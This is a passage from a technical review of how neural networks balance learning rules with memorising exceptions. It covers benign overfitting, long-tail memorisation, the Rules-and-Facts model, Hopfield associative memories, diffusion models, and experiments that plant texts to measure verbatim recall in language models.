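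The theorem covers one kind of linear model. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), the result can be very different if the inputs don't follow a bell curve and the learner measures the size of its weights in another way. Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection to the common explanation that deep networks generalise because training favours "simple" solutions. They point out that classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole set of models, and they know of none that links it to the simplicity of a single model. For instance, the learner in the fingerprint example does well only because the true pattern happens to lie in the strong feature. If the pattern lay in the tiny features, the same preference for small weights would leave most of it unlearned.

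### Why rare cases need memorising

Benign overfitting explains why memorising may do no harm, but not why a model should memorise, because under the same conditions a suitably regularised model does just as well without fitting the noise. Feldman (2019) offered a reason in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. In photographs and text, a few types of case are common and a great many are rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles. A large training set will contain many types exactly once.

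Suppose a training set contains only one penguin, labelled "bird", and the learner couldn't infer that label from the rest of the data. The learner can't tell whether penguins will make up one new photo in 50,000 or one in ten million. Memorising the label helps with later penguins if they are as common as one in 50,000, and is useless but almost harmless if they are as rare as one in ten million. The best policy is therefore to memorise the labels of all such one-off examples, including those that turn out to be useless. This holds even when some labels may be wrong, provided the label given is still the most likely one. A mislabelled photo of a common bird is different, because the learner can detect the mistake from the other photos and memorising it can do harm.

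Feldman calculated how much a learner's error rises if it doesn't memorise. The increase depends on how common a type is likely to be, given that it appeared exactly once. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 types, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples will be the only one of their type. Each type seen once has an expected frequency of about 0.47 in 50,000. A learner that fails to fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

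Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument on real data in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, using a definition from Feldman's paper. A network has memorised a label to the extent that training on that example raises its chance of getting the example right. Measuring this one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. For about 32% of the images, training on the image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all these images from the training set lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

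That difference is modest. Feldman and Zhang got better evidence by searching for single training images that had a large effect on single test images. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set). For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had a large effect. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, as the argument predicts.

By this argument, a learner trained on text should store whatever will help with later text, such as the spelling of a rare name. It should also store a much-quoted speech, because parts of it turn up again. Storing a passage that nobody will ever quote doesn't help, but a learner that has seen a passage only once can't be sure whether it will be quoted.

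### Rare parts in new combinations

A stored exception would be more useful if the learner could combine it with its other knowledge. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved that this can happen in a linear model, where the correct answer is the sum of the values of the features present. Suppose the model already knows that two common features, A and B, are worth 2 and 5. It sees A, B and a rare feature R together once, with the answer 10, so R is worth 3. It sees A with another rare feature, S, once, with the answer 1, so S is worth −1. It can then correctly answer 7 for B, R and S together, although R and S have never appeared in the same example.

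This works only if most training examples contain at most one rare feature. If R and S had appeared only together, training could not have determined their separate values. Zhou, Ma and Ge showed that the condition usually holds when rare features are rare enough. With noisy labels, the error on a new combination grows in proportion to the number of rare features in it.

They also tested neural networks on adding three handwritten digits shown as images. In one experiment they added ten characters from other alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each character once in training. The test images contained two of these characters together. A network that read each of the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18. With strong regularisation, which kept it from fully memorising the training data, its loss was 2.87. A network that mixed the three images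 from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without strong regularisation.

So memorisation supplied the parts, but the network's design determined whether it could combine them. The successful networks already treated the three images as separate items, which solves much of a problem about sums. Regularisation this strong may also have had effects besides preventing memorisation. Zhou, Ma and Ge add that memorising can harm composition if a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to coincide with an unrelated feature.

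### The Rules-and-Facts model

All this work judges a learner by its performance on new cases. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) also require the learner to recall the exceptions. They were motivated partly by the past-tense debate, and their model is simple enough to solve with equations.

Each input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The rule multiplies each number by its weight in a hidden list called the teacher, adds up the products, and labels the input +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A fraction 1 − ε of the training examples get this label. The rest, called "facts", are each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The learner sees the inputs and labels but not which examples are facts.

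Farné and colleagues then measure two errors. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule. The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set whose labels it fails to reproduce. Random guessing gives an error of 50% on either measure.

The facts look like noise to the learner. If ε is 0.1, 10% of the labels are random and half of those match the rule by chance, so the training set looks as if 5% of its labels are wrong. In the usual theory, the best learner recovers the rule despite those errors, but here it must also reproduce them.

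### Why a linear model has to choose

The simplest learner has the same form as the rule, with one weight for each of the d numbers. Its generalisation error depends only on the angle between its weights and the teacher's, treated as vectors. If the vectors are 36 degrees apart, it gets 20% of new inputs wrong.

If the learner found the teacher's weights exactly, it would get every new input right but only half of the facts, because the coin tosses had nothing to do with the teacher. It has no other weights to store the facts in, so it can recall more of them only by moving its weights away from the teacher's, which affects its answers on every input.

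Regularisation controls the compromise. A larger penalty on the weights makes the learner follow individual labels less closely, so adding some penalty brings it closer to the rule but makes it recall the facts less accurately. Farné and colleagues' formulas show this for ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples per input number, when training minimises the squared error. The table gives the results for the linear model and two of the larger models described below.

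| Learner | Errors on new inputs | Errors on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, almost no penalty | 22.9% | 19.6% |
| Linear, penalty set for the fewest errors on new inputs | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Larger model with a standard type of unit (ReLU), almost no penalty | 21.2% | 0% |
| Larger model with the best balance, almost no penalty | 20.8% | 0% |

The best possible learner of the rule would know how the data were generated but not which examples were facts, and it would get 20.1% of new inputs wrong.

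### One component for the rule, another for the facts

The larger models have a layer of units between the input and the output. The weights into this layer are random and fixed, and training changes only the weights out of it. Farné and colleagues mostly study the limit of infinitely many units, where the network becomes a kernel method. It then works like a vote among the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input.

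In this model, the similarity between two inputs is the sum of two terms, μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ², where ρ measures their overlap and equals 1 if they are identical. The constants μ₁ and μ⋆ depend on the type of unit in the layer. If the inputs are unrelated and each consists of 10,000 numbers, ρ is typically about 0.01 in size and ρ² about 0.0001.

The first part, μ₁²ρ, gives every training example a small influence on every input. Over thousands of examples these influences add up to a linear model, which can learn the rule. The second part, μ⋆²ρ², is large when an example is compared with itself and almost zero otherwise, so it works like the fingerprint in the benign-overfitting example. The learner can use it to change its answer on one training input by any amount while barely changing its answers on new inputs.

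This design uses one training procedure to set one list of output weights, and both the rule and the facts are spread over those weights, so it needs no second learning rule or second store. The rule and the facts rely on different components of the representation. This is closest to the third sense of "separate", a different part of one network, except that no particular unit belongs to the rule or to the facts.

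### The best balance

The second part also affects how well the model learns the rule. If the linear part had to fit every label by itself, it would follow the random ones too, so it benefits from some restraint. Farné and colleagues' formula for the best penalty, λ, can be written as

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The right-hand side is the total restraint that is best for learning the rule. The fact component provides μ⋆² of this restraint by absorbing what the rule can't fit, and the penalty has to provide the rest. If μ⋆² equals that total, the best penalty is zero. The model then learns the rule as well as any kernel method of this kind trained on squared error, and it recalls every fact.

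Only the ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆ matters, so Farné and colleagues express the balance as an angle, γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆). The best angle is

γ = arctan[(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2)].

If 10% of the examples are facts (ε = 0.1), (1 − ε)² is 0.81 and π/1.62 is 1.939. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.939, whose inverse square root is 1.032. The arctangent of 1.032 is 0.80 radians, or about 46 degrees, so the two components should be almost equally strong. If half of the examples are facts, the best angle falls to about 0.41 radians, which means a much stronger fact component. The best angle doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

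At a larger angle, the model can still learn the rule equally well, but only with a penalty that makes it forget some of the facts. At a smaller angle, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. Under hinge loss, another common way to measure the model's errors, no kernel both recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as possible, although the best ones come close.

These kernel methods learn the rule slowly, even with many examples. With squared error, their generalisation error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, whatever the penalty or the angle. The best possible learner's error falls in proportion to one over the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data cuts its error by a factor of 100 and the kernel method's by a factor of 10. Calculations with hinge loss suggest the same slow rate for kernel methods. Farné and colleagues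 leave open whether any network can learn the rule at the fast rate and still recall the facts.

The results also assume ample capacity, because a model with a finite layer of units recalls every fact only if the layer is wide enough. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) analyses learners that can store only a fixed amount of information and finds that rules and arbitrary facts compete for that capacity. It treats some hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models make, as a side effect of the model extending the confidence it learned from real facts to things that are not facts. A language model has to trade rules against facts for most of its training text, which is too large to store.

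### A trained network that kept every random label

The best angle depends on ε, so in the theory, choosing the right units requires knowing roughly how many facts there are. Farné and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could find a good balance by itself. They took 6,144 images from CIFAR10. The rule was that cats had the label +1 and dogs −1. The facts were 1,228 images of cars, each with a random label.

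The researchers trained a two-layer and a four-layer network, each with about 2.7 million weights, without regularisation. They then froze everything except the final output weights and recalculated those for hundreds of strengths of regularisation penalty. With the rest of the network fixed, they could find the exact best output weights for each strength. For comparison, they did the same with a two-layer network whose earlier weights were still random.

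With random features, the penalty that gave the fewest errors on new cats and dogs made the network forget a substantial share of the car labels. Training the two-layer network improved both its accuracy on new images and its recall, but some of the trade-off between them remained. The trade-off disappeared in the four-layer network, which still returned the right label for all 1,228 cars at the penalty that was best on new images.

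This is the clearest evidence in the study that a single network trained by gradient descent can learn a rule and store arbitrary exceptions without sacrificing either, but it has weaknesses. The researchers used the test images to choose the best penalty, although this affects the error rate more than the comparison. The exceptions were also all cars, while the rule covered only cats and dogs, so the network could tell from the picture whether the rule applied. In the mathematical model, nothing in the input distinguishes the exceptions from the examples that follow the rule.

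The experiment also doesn't explain how training produced such a good representation. The theory covers fixed features, whereas the four-layer network learned its own. Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth was the reason, since the two networks also differed in other ways. When they repeated the test by retraining whole networks at each penalty strength, the deeper ones showed the same tendency, but some runs reached their time limit before they had converged.

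### From labels to texts

Next-token prediction is also classification, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the label. Reciting a memorised passage therefore requires a stored fact at each point where general knowledge of the language would not give the right word. Even a 1% error rate would spoil a long recitation, such as that of the 30,000-word play. The theory and the four-layer network both reach zero errors, which would be good enough if the result carried over to text.

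Whether they do is uncertain, because the mathematical model can store a fact so easily only if the inputs have almost nothing in common. Successive points in a play share nearly all of their preceding text, and one play's phrases occur in many others. A correction at one point could therefore spread to its neighbours, which can't happen with lists of random numbers. Farné and colleagues found that realistic inputs matter even for photographs. They built two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆, which the theory predicts will perform identically. They did on random inputs, but their errors differed on CIFAR10 images.

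## Theory: associative memories that recall stored patterns and produce new ones

Unlike the Rules-and-Facts model, which stores a label for each input, an associative memory stores the input itself and returns the whole pattern when given part of it. This is closer to reciting a play from its opening line. Physicists have studied these networks since the early 1980s. For most of that time they treated any stable output other than a stored pattern as a fault, but recent work treats some of these outputs as generalisation.

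### The Hopfield network

The best-known associative memory comes from Hopfield (1982), *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*. Each of its N units has the value +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. A pattern is one setting of all the units, such as a black-and-white picture with one unit per pixel.

The network stores patterns by Hebbian learning. For each pattern, the weight between two units rises by 1/N if they have the same value in that pattern and falls by 1/N if they differ. To recall a pattern, the program sets the units to a damaged copy of it, called the cue. Each unit then multiplies the value of every other unit by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The program repeats this until no unit changes.

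With one stored pattern, the total at each unit is the pattern's value there times the overlap, which is the share of units where the cue matches the pattern minus the share where it doesn't. Any cue that matches the pattern at more than half of the units therefore restores it in one round. Each additional stored pattern adds noise to the totals. With P unrelated patterns, the typical size of this noise is √(P/N).

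Suppose 1,000 units store 50 patterns, and a cue sets 600 units correctly and the rest at random. The overlap is 0.6 and the noise is typically 0.22, so only about four units are wrong after one round. The next round corrects nearly all of them.

*The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) uses the common picture of a landscape with each stored pattern at the bottom of a valley. The network starts at the cue and moves downhill until it reaches a stable state, which further updates leave unchanged. The set of starting points that lead to a given stable state is its basin of attraction.

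The network can hold about 0.138 unrelated patterns per unit, or 138 for 1,000 units. At that number, it still recalls about 98% of each pattern correctly. Beyond this limit, wrong units add noise that makes more units wrong, and the network loses all its memories at once.

Even a lightly loaded network has stable states that nobody stored. One example is a mixture of three stored patterns, in which each unit takes the value that at least two of them share. The mixture has an overlap of 0.5 with each pattern, so each pattern pushes every unit towards that pattern's value with a strength of 0.5. The net push is 1.5 on units where all three patterns agree and 0.5 where one disagrees. The mixture stays stable as long as the noise is well below 0.5, and a network that reaches it has blended three memories into one. Heavier loads add stable states that look random.

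### From patterns to sequences

The learning rule stores a sequence by linking each pattern to the next. It changes the weight from unit j to unit i according to the value of j in the current pattern and the value of i in the next one. When the units are in pattern A, their summed inputs push them into B and then into C, so the network plays through the sequence instead of settling into one pattern.

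According to *Phase Diagram and Storage Capacity of Sequence Processing Neural Networks*, such networks can store about 0.269 patterns per unit, nearly twice the limit for separate patterns. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) increases this capacity by comparing the current state with the stored patterns more sharply. *Beyond Fixed Points* (2026) proves that the number of repeating sequences a network can hold can grow faster than any power of its size. The proof specifies the weights, but how a network could learn them remains an open question.

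More capacity does not prevent errors when stored sequences share patterns. Suppose a network stores two sequences, A B C D and X B C Y, in which each letter is an unrelated pattern. The rule links A to B, X to B, B to C (twice), C to D and C to Y. If the network starts at A, it moves to B and then to C, where the links push it equally towards D and Y. D and Y agree on about half of the units, which take the shared value. On the other half, the pushes cancel and noise determines the values. The resulting pattern matches D and Y on about three-quarters of the units each, so it is neither.

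If the network starts at X, the same thing happens, because its state at C doesn't depend on how it got there. This problem occurs throughout text, since thousands of different words can follow a word like "the". To recall a text, a network needs a state that depends on more than the latest word.

Yet the same forgetting allows new combinations. *Multiple-Timescale Neural Networks* (Kurikawa and Kaneko, 2021) gives the example of a rat that learns that stimulus A leads to B and then to a reward, C, and later learns that a new stimulus, A′, also leads to B. A network that links only neighbouring patterns will produce A′ B C, a sequence it was never trained on. A network that required the whole history to match would have nothing to recall after A′ B.

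Kurikawa and Kaneko's network both recalls stored sequences and generates new ones. Its fast units produce the patterns, and its slow units keep a trace of earlier patterns and feed it back. Its learning rule changes each connection using only the activity of the two units it joins. With this one rule, the network can produce sequences that depend on history and make the A′ B C inference, so the two abilities here need different speeds of activity but not different learning rules.

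### TEMECOR

*A Combinatorial Neural Network Exhibiting Episodic and Semantic Memory Properties* (Rinkus, 1996) presents a network, TEMECOR, that handles context differently. It gives the same item a different internal code in each new context. The network has an input layer for the features of the current item and a second layer divided into groups. Only some of the groups, such as 10 out of 100, are active at a time. Each active group has one active unit, and the set of active units is the code.

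The network uses one code for C after A B and another for C after X B. A Hebbian rule gives the weights from each code to the next a value of 1, so the first code for C can lead to D and the second to Y. The network can store a sequence after a single presentation.

*A Cortex-inspired Associative Memory with O(1) Time Complexity Learning, Recall, and Recognition* (Rinkus, 2006) describes a revised version with one active unit in every group, so eight groups of ten units allow 100 million codes. Each unit's score is the support it gets from the current item multiplied by the support it gets from the previous code. The network averages the best score in each group to get a familiarity value between 0 and 1, which determines how it chooses the next code. At 1, it reactivates the old code. At 0, it picks a unit at random in each group, and in between, units with high scores are more likely to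 be picked. Similar moments therefore get overlapping codes.

In one test, Rinkus presented five sequences of five items to this version, once each. Given the first item of a sequence, it reproduced every feature of the rest. When Rinkus changed four of the ten active features in every item, the network still reactivated the original codes with about 95% accuracy.

The 1996 version, with purely random codes, stored much more. It learned about 2,670 ten-item sequences drawn from a set of only 100 items, so each item appeared in about 267 places. But random codes don't preserve similarity, so that version couldn't generalise. In the thesis, the enhanced version has separate groups of settings for capacity, for generalisation and for a balance between them, which suggests that capacity and generalisation compete within one set of weights.

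Rinkus presents TEMECOR as an existence proof that one set of weights can hold both memories of particular events and general knowledge, against the view that they need separate systems. The proof covers only a narrow kind of general knowledge. When TEMECOR receives a new sequence, it returns the most similar stored one, so it recognizes variants of old sequences but doesn't compose new ones.

The network also has trouble with sequences that begin alike. The 100,000 or so English words all start with one of 26 letters, so 26 starting codes would have to carry the links to all of them. Because the weights never decrease, those links would soon fill up.

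### When mixtures become useful

Mixtures are errors in Hopfield's network because the stored patterns are unrelated. This changes if the patterns are built from shared parts. Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, studied examples built from a hidden list of features, each a random pattern. To make an example, one can pick three features, reverse some of them at random and give each unit the majority value. With 100 features, there are 161,700 ways to pick three and eight ways to reverse them, or about 1.3 million possible examples.

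Kalaj and colleagues stored examples with the ordinary Hebbian rule and never showed the network the hidden features. With few examples, each one was stable, as in any Hopfield network. As the number grew, the examples interfered with each other and became unstable. With more still, the hidden features became stable, as *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) had already found. When the number grew further, the stored examples became stable again, and so did examples that the network had never stored.

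This happens because each example has an overlap of 0.5 with each of its three features. When the rule adds up the weights for thousands of examples, the contributions from each feature accumulate, while whatever is peculiar to one example averages out. The weights end up close to what they would be if the features were stored directly. As calculated above, majority mixtures of three stored patterns are stable, and here those mixtures are exactly the possible examples.

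This result is striking, but the stored examples are stable again because every possible example is stable, so this is not recall in the usual sense. The network has learned something like the rules for forming examples, but nothing distinguishes the ones it stored. Kalaj and colleagues also tested only whether the network left a new example unchanged, not whether it could produce one from scratch.

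### Hebbian learning inside gradient descent

Language models learn by gradient descent, not by Hebb's rule. *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) show how closely the two learning methods are related. Both papers use a network of ±1 units like Hopfield's, but train each unit to predict its value from the values of all the others.

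Let f be the weighted total that unit i receives. The network gives the value s (+1 or −1) a probability of eˢᶠ/(eᶠ + e⁻ᶠ). The margin, M, is f times the correct value, so it is positive when the total pushes the unit the right way. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct value, as in next-token prediction. For each training pattern x, gradient descent changes the weight from unit j to unit i in proportion to

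xᵢ xⱼ × (1 − tanh M).

The first part, xᵢxⱼ, is the Hebbian rule, which is positive if the two units have the same value and negative if they differ. The second part, 1 − tanh M, shrinks as the margin M grows. It equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct value, so it is twice the probability of the wrong value.

Before training, all the weights are zero and p is 0.5, so the second part is 1 for every unit and every pattern. The first step of gradient descent on the whole training set is therefore exactly Hopfield's storage rule, up to a constant. Later steps still apply the Hebbian rule, but mainly to patterns that the network does not yet predict well. A unit predicted with p = 0.9 contributes only 0.2 times the Hebbian change, and one with p = 0.99 only 0.02 times. If the network is wrong and gives the correct value a probability of 0.1, the unit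 contributes 1.8 times the Hebbian change.

In this setting, gradient descent already contains the Hebbian storage rule, so adding that rule separately would supply nothing new. Gradient descent also stores more patterns. D'Amico and colleagues trained such networks on random patterns at 0.4 patterns per unit, nearly three times Hopfield's limit, and the networks still restored damaged copies. The basins of attraction shrank to almost nothing only above about one pattern per unit. The weights did not have to be the same in both directions, which matters because the weights in ordinary language models aren't.

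With more data, networks trained with the same rule generalised instead of recalling their training examples exactly. When D'Amico and colleagues trained on small sets of handwritten digits, the training images were stable states of the network. On larger sets, training images and unseen images both moved to nearby stable states that matched them on roughly 92% of the pixels. For two families of proteins, the match was only 55 to 60% of the amino acids.

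The same algebra works for sequences. If xⱼ comes from the current pattern and xᵢ from the next one, the update is the rule that links successors, multiplied by the same shrinking factor. But a network trained by gradient descent still needs context. In the example with D and Y, the best it can do at C is p = 0.5 for the units on which they differ.

The equivalence is exact only for a network with a single layer of weights. In a deeper network, each weight still changes by the activity of the sending unit times a signal at the receiving unit, but in the hidden layers this signal comes from errors passed back from the output. The two rules also differ in speed. A Hebbian step stores a pattern after one presentation, while D'Amico and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data to get the large basins.

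### Language diffusion models

Pham and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in language diffusion models. In training, the program replaces some tokens of a real passage with random ones, and the network learns to predict the original token at every position. To generate text, the model starts from random tokens and revises the whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right. This resembles recall in a Hopfield network, which also moves step by step from a corrupted pattern to a clean one.

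They trained 162 models of three sizes, the smallest with about 24 million weights, on passages of 128 tokens. Each model learned from a different share of the same text collection, from 0.01% to all of it. The researchers then took 5,000 passages from a model's training set and 5,000 unseen ones, corrupted them to various degrees and ran the revision process. They mainly measured the share of replaced tokens that the model restored.

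Models trained on the smallest shares of the collection restored their training passages perfectly but failed on unseen ones, often changing even intact tokens. As the training set grew, the recovery rate fell for training passages and rose for unseen ones until the two were equal. Given a heavily corrupted training passage, a model trained on less than 0.1% of the collection restored the original text. A model of the same size trained on the whole collection restored some words and changed others, producing a new sentence.

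In larger models, the two rates met only at a larger training set. A network with more weights can store more passages individually, and while it has room for all of them, storing them gives a lower training loss than learning general patterns. Pham's thesis reports the same delay in image-generating diffusion models. Between copying and generalising, these models also repeatedly generated some images that were not in the training set, which made up a small share of their output. These images are the counterpart of Hopfield's unwanted mixtures.

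The thesis shows the three stages in a model trained on points from a circle. With two training points, the model reproduced those points. With about nine, it also settled on a few specific points that were not in the data. With 1,000, it had learned the whole circle, with no preferred points.

The text results are weaker evidence for associative memory than the paper's title suggests. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a model can restore a missing word in an unseen sentence because it predicts well from context, without any basin of attraction around that sentence. They reply that the revision process stays close to the original sentence instead of moving to an unrelated one, and that many of the "errors" are valid alternative words. They also point out that restoring a damaged passage differs from producing it from scratch, so their restoration rates do not measure how often a model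 would output its training text.

The best case for one network doing both is the middle of the transition, where the model still restores training passages better than unseen ones but has begun to restore those too. The least favourable case is where the two rates meet, because a model that restores training passages no better than unseen ones shows no sign, on average, of remembering them in particular. An average over 5,000 passages could hide a few that stayed memorised, though, and the experiment did not vary how often a passage was repeated. Some tokens remained almost certain even in the models trained on all the data. Pham and colleagues suspect that these are function words and common idioms, which would be small fixed pieces inside otherwise new sentences.

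### Models that write from left to right

The models behind most chatbots write one token at a time and never revise earlier ones. Their training also raises the probability of the correct token given its context. In the final layer of weights, each update strengthens the connections from active units to the token that came next, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It weakens their connections to every other token in proportion to that token's predicted probability. Both changes shrink as the model becomes more certain of the correct token. The link between Hebbian learning and gradient descent therefore carries over to this layer almost unchanged.

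These models can also handle A B C D and X B C Y. They compute the next token from all the preceding text, so C after A B and C after X B are different inputs. Kalaj et al. and Pham both point out that attention, the mechanism these models use to consult that text, is closely related to newer associative memories. Attention compares the current position with earlier ones and returns a weighted average that favours the best matches. The stored patterns here are in the prompt, whereas a model reciting a play from its first line has to retrieve the rest from its weights.

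The results on stable states transfer less well to models that generate text from left to right. A Hopfield network or a diffusion model can correct a wrong unit or token in a later round, but a left-to-right model has to continue from text that contains its mistake. These studies did not test whether such a model returns to a memorised passage after a wrong word. Pham and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to large language models.

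The size of the training set relative to the network should matter for left-to-right models too, because any network has limited capacity. But their training text repeats some passages much more often than others. In the formula above, each repetition of a passage adds another Hebbian update until the passage is securely stored. A model could therefore treat an ordinary training sentence just like an unseen one and still recite a speech that appeared on hundreds of web pages.

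## Training experiments with planted texts

Repetition should determine which texts a model can recite, but for most released models nobody outside the developer knows how often a given text occurred in training. Some researchers therefore plant texts by choosing passages absent from the training data and inserting each one a fixed number of times. They then test whether the trained model can reproduce the rest of a passage when given its opening.

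### Passages planted in a half-trained model

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, worked with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training text and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). Huang and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint on the same further text, except that one copy also received the planted passages at regular intervals. Any difference between the two copies must come from those passages.

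They planted 100 passages of 256 tokens, taken from web pages newer than Pythia's training text, and a second set made by shuffling the tokens within each passage. To measure recall, they prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from a passage and used greedy decoding. A passage's score was the longest run of correct tokens the model produced from any of these prompts.

The model recalled little of a passage after training on it once. The run of correct tokens was longest 25 to 100 training steps later, and even then the version with 6.9 billion weights reproduced only about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. This test used batches of 128 examples. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so a passage seen once had even less influence on the weights there.

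Yet the finished Pythia models appear to recite some texts that occur only once or a few times in their training data. Huang and colleagues inspected these cases by hand. About half were templates whose variable parts the prompt already supplied, and others were close variants of common texts or regular patterns such as numbered lists. One was a list of medical abbreviations that occurs once in the training data. A checkpoint saved before the model had trained on that list could already complete it, so the model was drawing on general knowledge.

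Next they planted passages in checkpoints from 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps into training. Later checkpoints, which predict English better, memorised longer stretches after seeing a passage the same number of times. The model with 2.8 billion weights also memorised more after seeing a passage 20 times than the one with 160 million did after 40. In most of these tests the models recalled shuffled passages less well than the originals. If recall worked by attaching a text to some unusual cue, the shuffled passages should have been at least as easy to recall, because they are full of unusual sequences.

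### Where the recited words come from

Huang and colleagues then traced what produced each recited word. They ran a model on the opening of a memorised passage, replaced its internal activity at one token and one layer with activity from random text, and checked whether the next word changed. If the opening triggered the whole passage, every recited word should depend on the opening.

Many of the recited words did not depend on the opening, and the share that did fell as the recitation went on. Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the model's activity at the name "Dursley", but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had just written. The words that depended on earlier activity relied mostly on the middle layers,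 where the activity represents something more abstract than the exact word. Openings about "Mr and Mrs Weasley" or "Mr and Mrs Slytherin" produced the same continuation.

In a further test on the 160-million-weight model, Huang and colleagues copied internal activity from the twin that had seen the planted passages into the twin that had not. This could make the second twin produce the next word or two of a passage, but hardly ever four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second twin used its own weights for that layer, so memorising the passage had evidently left most of the model's computation unchanged. The second twin also predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens correctly without any copied activity. A few components in the lower layers differed more, and the researchers think these probably hold some of the memorised information.

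Huang and colleagues tried three published methods for making a model forget particular passages. After two of them, 22% of the passages could still be recovered in full from their original openings, and 56% when the researchers varied the openings. The methods also made the models worse at predicting other text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that repeated passages come to depend on the components that do general prediction, and proved in a controlled setting that gradient descent favours such shared solutions. These experiments used small models, but they also count against the idea that recitation develops in a separate part of the network.

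### Books repeated up to 128 times

A play is much longer than twelve tokens, or even a few hundred. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) planted much longer texts. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from out-of-copyright books. Each book passage had 8,192 tokens, exactly filling the context window, which is the longest text the model can read at once. They planted 500 passages for each of several repetition counts from 1 to 128.

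They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and tested continuations of up to 8,000 tokens. The table shows the longest continuation of any passage without a mistake, with the number of passages whose continuations reached that length in brackets.

| Size of model | Seen 8 times | Seen 16 times | Seen 32 times | Seen 64 times | Seen 128 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | under 50 | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
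| 3 billion weights | under 50 | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion weights | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

After training on each passage 128 times, the largest model reproduced about half of them perfectly for 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words. This largely removes the doubt that a network can store exceptions in running text as exactly as it can for unrelated inputs, because gradient descent stored the right next token at thousands of consecutive positions.

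To test whether planted texts make models worse at other tasks, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with and without planted passages, biographies and test questions, some repeated 256 times. The models with planted texts did just as well on general language tasks, but the planted material was at most 0.08% of the training tokens. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which performance fell significantly once repeated text passed about 3% of the total.

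### Why recall works best from the beginning

Xu and colleagues also varied the length and position of the prompt. Short prompts from the start of the window worked best. In the smaller models, recall fell as the prompt grew, even though a longer opening identifies the passage more securely. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began 64 or 128 tokens into the passage. Longer prompts helped in those cases, but never enough to match a prompt from the first token.

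Their explanation is that the models use the earliest tokens in the window as an anchor for retrieval. Every planted passage had started at the beginning of the window, so its tokens appeared in the same positions every time. Attention also tends to give unusual weight to the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues suspected that the anchor was the special marker that opens each document, so they retrained the smallest model with that marker hidden. Recall from the start of the passage barely changed, so the model could use the text itself as the anchor.

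They then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each planted sequence with unrelated book text and tested recall of the rest. Even after 128 repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model's continuations were no closer to the original than two unrelated texts are to each other. The model had still learned something about these passages, since its average uncertainty over the next token fell from the equivalent of 82 equally likely options for passages seen once to 3.6 for those seen 128 times. For passages that started at the beginning of the window, it was 1.01 after 128 repetitions.

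The experiment changed both the depth of the passage and the text before it, so it doesn't separate their effects. It does show that a failed recitation is weak evidence that a network has stored nothing. It also suggests that a model might be unable to start reciting a play from the middle of the third act, even if it could recite the same lines after starting from the beginning.

When these models failed to recall a passage, they did not always write something new and sensible. For passages that the largest model had seen once, its continuations from the start of the window were repetitive, with less than half the variety of words in the real text. Greedy decoding tends to cause repetition, but it can't be the whole cause here, because the same decoding produced much more varied continuations in the experiment with replaced beginnings. Xu and colleagues suggest that the cause is a failure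 of retrieval. If they are right, failed recall can keep a network from composing sensible new text, at least when it is prompted with the opening of a half-learned book.

### Bursts and patterns

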